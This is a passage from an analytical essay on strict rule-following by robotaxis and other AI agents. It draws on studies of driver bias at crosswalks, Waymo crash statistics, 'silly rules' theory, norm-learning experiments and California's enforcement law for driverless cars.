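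Oregon law doesn't require drivers to stop until a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing. These men stayed on the kerb, so the experiment measured courtesy. A car that did only what the law requires could have driven past all six, which would have treated them equally but made each of them wait longer.

Drivers still show bias where the law requires them to stop for pedestrians. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017) found that at a crossing in a high-income part of Las Vegas, more cars drove through while a Black woman was already in the roadway than while a white woman was. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) compared drivers' behavior at one Portland junction before and after the city painted stripes and put up signs telling drivers to stop. Before the change,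 few drivers stopped for anybody, and race and sex made little difference. Afterwards many more stopped, but less often for Black pedestrians and for men, and they pulled up closer to Black pedestrians. Stopping had become common but not automatic, so drivers could still choose whom to stop for.

Kahn and colleagues recommend crossings that make yielding seem less optional, along with stricter enforcement. A robotaxi that stops for everyone at a crossing would serve the same purpose if its sensors detect everyone equally well. If drivers copy the car ahead, the robotaxi might also lead others to stop, though nobody seems to have tested this.

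Written rules can be unfair too. Tennant and colleagues recount that British motoring clubs advertised on the covers of the first Highway Code in 1931. The Code's architect, vice-chairman of one of these clubs, argued for tolerating speeding drivers and exerting more control over how pedestrians crossed. An agent that strictly follows such a code treats all pedestrians alike, but it also enforces whatever advantage the code gives to cars.

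### The crash record of robotaxis

Safety is the largest gain claimed for machines that obey traffic law. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the reduction was 95 per cent. Turnbull (2026), in *Driverless cars can be unnerving, but what does Waymo's safety research say?*, adds that injury crashes were 93 per cent lower for pedestrians and 86 per cent lower for cyclists.

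The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, has made its own comparison of crashes involving self-driving cars and human drivers. Such comparisons are difficult mainly because companies have had to report even trivial contact by a self-driving car, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of the crashes, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human driver. They compared those 64, over about 50 million miles, with police records for human drivers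 in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side impact or angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hitting the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
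| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

If close following or unexpected braking were a serious problem around robotaxis, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human drivers. They probably rear-ended Waymos less often, although the reduction was much smaller than for crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to support any conclusion.

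Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) mainly objects that human drivers set too low a bar for safety. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, noting that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a car safe. Streetsblog USA also suggests that uneven police reporting may explain why Waymo's advantage was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. The injury figures support this explanation. Police are more likely to hear about injuries than dents, and for injury crashes alone Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was also about 76 per cent, though that figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

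Other weaknesses make the record look better than it is. Almost half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The study recorded no deaths, but a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and about a third of the time it would have had none by chance. Crash data also leave out most of the harm from cars that stop where they shouldn't, such as the Waymos that blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut.

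Even so, the evidence that these cars crash less is strong. It is much weaker evidence for strict rule-following, because robotaxis also can't be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, and they can see in every direction at once. More than four fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after the period IIHS studied, and many of those came after Waymo had made its cars more assertive. Its injury crash rate was still 82 per cent below the human rate, almost the same as the 81 per cent IIHS found for the earlier years. The methods differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the safety benefit does not seem to have depended on the cars' earlier, more deferential driving.

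The fourth premise depends heavily on how much of the safety benefit comes from strict rule-following. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars were in 1.21 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose that preventing one such crash is worth 10,000 hours of other people's time. The benefit is then worth 12,100 hours per million miles, so a robotaxi would have to delay other people by a total of about 44 seconds per mile before the delay outweighed the safety. But if strict rule-following produces only a tenth of the benefit, it justifies only about 4 seconds of delay per mile. A car that held up five others for one second each per mile would exceed that, and its designers could remove the delay while keeping the other nine tenths of the safety benefit.

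The figure of 10,000 hours is invented, and people lose more than time when a custom disappears. Still, the calculation suggests that the premise is probably false if we compare a robotaxi with a human driver. It may be true if we compare a strict robotaxi with an equally attentive one that sometimes bends a rule.

### What obeying pointless rules can show

Strict compliance might even strengthen coordination between people. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that groups benefit from "silly" rules. A rule is silly in their sense if obeying it does not directly affect anyone else's welfare, as with many dress codes. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men put only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips recorded by ethnographers, the men carried 402 arrows and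 used nine. The others mocked one man who made extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he did not socialise with the rest of the village.

People in any group need to know whether others will enforce the rules that matter, such as the rule against theft. They seldom see a theft, but because they see arrows every day, they can notice whether their neighbours object to one with the wrong feathers. Neighbours who do would probably object to theft as well.

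In the model, a group member meets someone who might break a rule while another member looks on. That person obeys only if the onlooker punishes violations. If the rule is important, the first member gains a fixed amount when it is obeyed and loses the same amount when it is broken. Ignoring other small losses, members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of them punish violations. Nobody knows the true share of punishers, so members estimate it from what they have seen and leave if it looks too low.

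Suppose that 80 per cent of members punish, but a false rumour has made one member as pessimistic as if they had met two punishers and four non-punishers. That member estimates the share of punishers at 2/6, or 33 per cent. After five more meetings, typically with four punishers and one non-punisher, the estimate rises to 6/11, or 55 per cent, and staying looks worthwhile. The member has to risk a loss five times to learn this if all five meetings concern important rules, but only once if four of them concern silly rules.

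Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. When agents lost little by upholding silly rules, groups with many of these rules were better at surviving a false alarm about enforcement. Those groups also broke up faster when enforcement really had failed, an advantage because membership was no longer worthwhile. But when each meeting reduced a punisher's payoff by 2 per cent of what was at stake in an important meeting, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly and those with the fewest survived.

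*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a later simulation without the assumption that agents already know how to enforce rules. Its agents learned by trial and error to gather coloured berries. One colour was poisonous, but the harm came 100 steps later, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. Agents could also give up 20 points to take 35 from another agent, for a net gain of 15 if the target had eaten a forbidden berry. Forbidding the poisonous berry helped the agents. Forbidding a harmless berry as well gave them more practice at punishing, so they learned to enforce and obey both taboos faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of learning.

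On this view, AI agents that visibly keep even minor rules could reassure people that the rules still hold. That conclusion needs several assumptions beyond the rules being easy to follow. In the model, obedience is informative because it depends on whether an onlooker would punish. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit even on an empty road would keep to it anywhere, so people can't learn from its obedience whether their neighbours would enforce the limit. If only 30 per cent of people would enforce a rule, but half of all encounters are with agents that always obey, people who can't tell these agents from others see obedience 65 per cent of the time and may wrongly think the norm is well supported. The berry-gathering agents also needed violations to practise on, which an agent that never breaks a rule doesn't provide.

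The argument also depends on everyone agreeing on what the rules are. No statute governs the colour of the feathers on an Awá arrow, so an AI agent that followed only written law could use any colour. The theory therefore supports agents that learn a community's customs at least as much as agents that obey its laws. It does not settle which an agent should follow when law and custom conflict, as they do at the Pittsburgh light.

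### Learning customs and responding to people

Designers and lawmakers can respond to that conflict in several ways, and each protects something different.

| Response | What it protects | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns local conventions | Existing customs and the time they save | Fair treatment, where the custom is unfair |
| The agent responds to what the other person does | People's practice in negotiating | Predictability, and resistance to bullying |
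| A strict agent passes exceptions to a person | The written rule and that person's judgment | Speed, above all when many cases arrive at once |
| Lawmakers change the written rule | Clear expectations for everyone | Local variation |

The most detailed test of norm-learning is *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026). In the study, 96 people in China played a keyboard game in which one player controlled a pedestrian, another controlled a vehicle, and both wanted to cross a junction first. Players started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50 more, while a collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

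The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 of these encounters and identified three features of successful ones: it was clear early who would go first, one player pressed ahead while the other held back, and the player with the better position or speed usually got priority. Five small language models did poorly when given only a description of the task. Three of them raised the risk of a collision without getting through first any more often, and GPT-5.4-Mini was too cautious. Adding the three features to their instructions as principles improved all five.

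Language models are too slow to play such a game live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the program with the three principles played against people, their combined score was nearly four times as high as with the program that lacked the principles, and 43 per cent higher than that of pairs of people. But a program that simply put avoiding collisions first came within 12 per cent of that score and beat the human pairs by about 28 per cent, so caution alone accounted for much of the improvement over people.

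The program also learned an unequal norm. Even when the vehicle and the pedestrian started from equal positions, the vehicle usually went first, probably because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision. An agent that learns from human conduct can pick up this kind of pattern as easily as a useful one. If it learned from the drivers in Portland, it might learn to pass Black pedestrians more often. Its designers would have to decide which customs to leave out, using some standard other than custom.

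An agent can also adjust to the person in front of it. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 drivers from New York City met self-driving cars at virtual junctions without traffic lights. One kind of car had learned from encounters between human drivers and decided whether to yield as the situation developed. Another always yielded, and a third never did. Drivers felt less stress and hesitated less with the responsive car. The researchers trained it on human encounters partly because drivers from different groups can misread each other. Sociologists attribute some crashes, which they call "social accidents", to these misreadings.

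Neither of the inflexible cars was a strict rule-follower, and the experiment did not include one. A strict car would have yielded when the other driver had the right of way and gone ahead when it had the right of way itself. Responsiveness may also encourage drivers to pressure a car once they learn that it gives way under pressure, and a single session would not reveal this.

### Passing exceptions to a person

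A strict agent does less harm if it recognises that a case is unusual and asks a person. No experiment seems to have compared this arrangement with the others. Its main weakness is that many agents may ask at once. If 4,000 robotaxis each need 30 seconds of a person's attention at the same moment, 100 staff take 20 minutes to answer them all. Waymo had this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

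The arrangement suits an insurer better than a junction because a claimant with a late form can wait until the next morning. It also gives clerks the practice they need with hard cases. But it brings back discretion, so a clerk might accept a late form from one kind of claimant and refuse it from another, much as drivers in Portland treated pedestrians unequally. An insurer can look for this by comparing clerks' decisions on similar cases, which a city cannot easily do with thousands of drivers.

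### Changing the written rules

When a custom is better than the law, lawmakers can change the law, much as Pittsburgh changed its signals at 40th Street and Penn Avenue. According to Tennant and colleagues, researchers working with a self-driving car company proposed a "Digital Highway Code" in 2019. It would set out in machine-readable form when a car may mount the pavement, pass a broken traffic light or cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. A strict agent could then do what a sensible driver does without breaking any rule.

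Tennant and colleagues warn that such a code could also turn advice into fixed requirements. The British Highway Code separates what drivers "must" do, which is law, from what they "should" do, which is advice that a court may take into account. A programmer has to turn both into instructions, and may lose the distinction. Companies may also end up writing rules for everyone else. The computer scientist who found the law incomplete thought the cars' own rules would educate people, and asked why lawmakers shouldn't then change the law to match. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* makes the general point that technologies create new rules as well as operating under existing ones.

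New rules may also affect human drivers in unexpected ways. In *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars*, Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez (2019) had 326 people choose repeatedly between driving fast, driving slowly and letting an automated car drive. Those who did not crash earned £28 for driving fast, £14 for driving slowly or £7 for using the automated car. Faster driving by anyone raised the crash risk for everyone except those in automated cars, who never crashed. At the average speed in the basic version of the experiment, a fast driver could expect to earn about £15 and a slow one about £8.50.

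| | Fast | Slow | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 46.7% | 19.7% | 33.6% |
| Moral labels ("reckless", "safe") | 46.0% | 21.0% | 33.0% |
| Fixed fine | 48.7% | 20.8% | 30.5% |
| Fine that drivers paid to increase | 44.5% | 23.7% | 31.8% |

Only the last policy changed people's choices significantly. It let each driver spend £1 to add £2.50 to the fine for driving fast. Cabrales and colleagues think that people respond more to a norm they enforce themselves. But the fixed fine was only £4, and a fast driver who avoided a crash had a one in four chance of paying it, so it took about 55p off an expected £15. The drivers' own fine was larger than that £4 if at least two of them contributed, and its size may have mattered more than who chose it.

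Even then, average speed hardly changed. As fast driving became rarer, the road became safer, and some people who would have chosen the automated car seem to have driven themselves instead. This is a form of risk compensation, and it suggests that a rule against dangerous driving could slow the adoption of safer cars. But the participants were choosing how to travel, so the experiment does not show how they would treat a robotaxi they met on the road.

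California has changed how it enforces existing traffic rules against driverless cars. Officers used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the law, as when two officers saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in San Bruno. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit.

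The notices should discourage illegal U-turns, but they may also discourage useful departures from the rules. A human driver who crosses a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck relies on any officer who sees it to let it pass, and most officers presumably do. A company with thousands of cars cannot count on the same tolerance from every officer, and each notice goes to the agency that can suspend its service. The company may decide that having its cars wait behind the truck is safer for its business, even though this delays everyone behind them.
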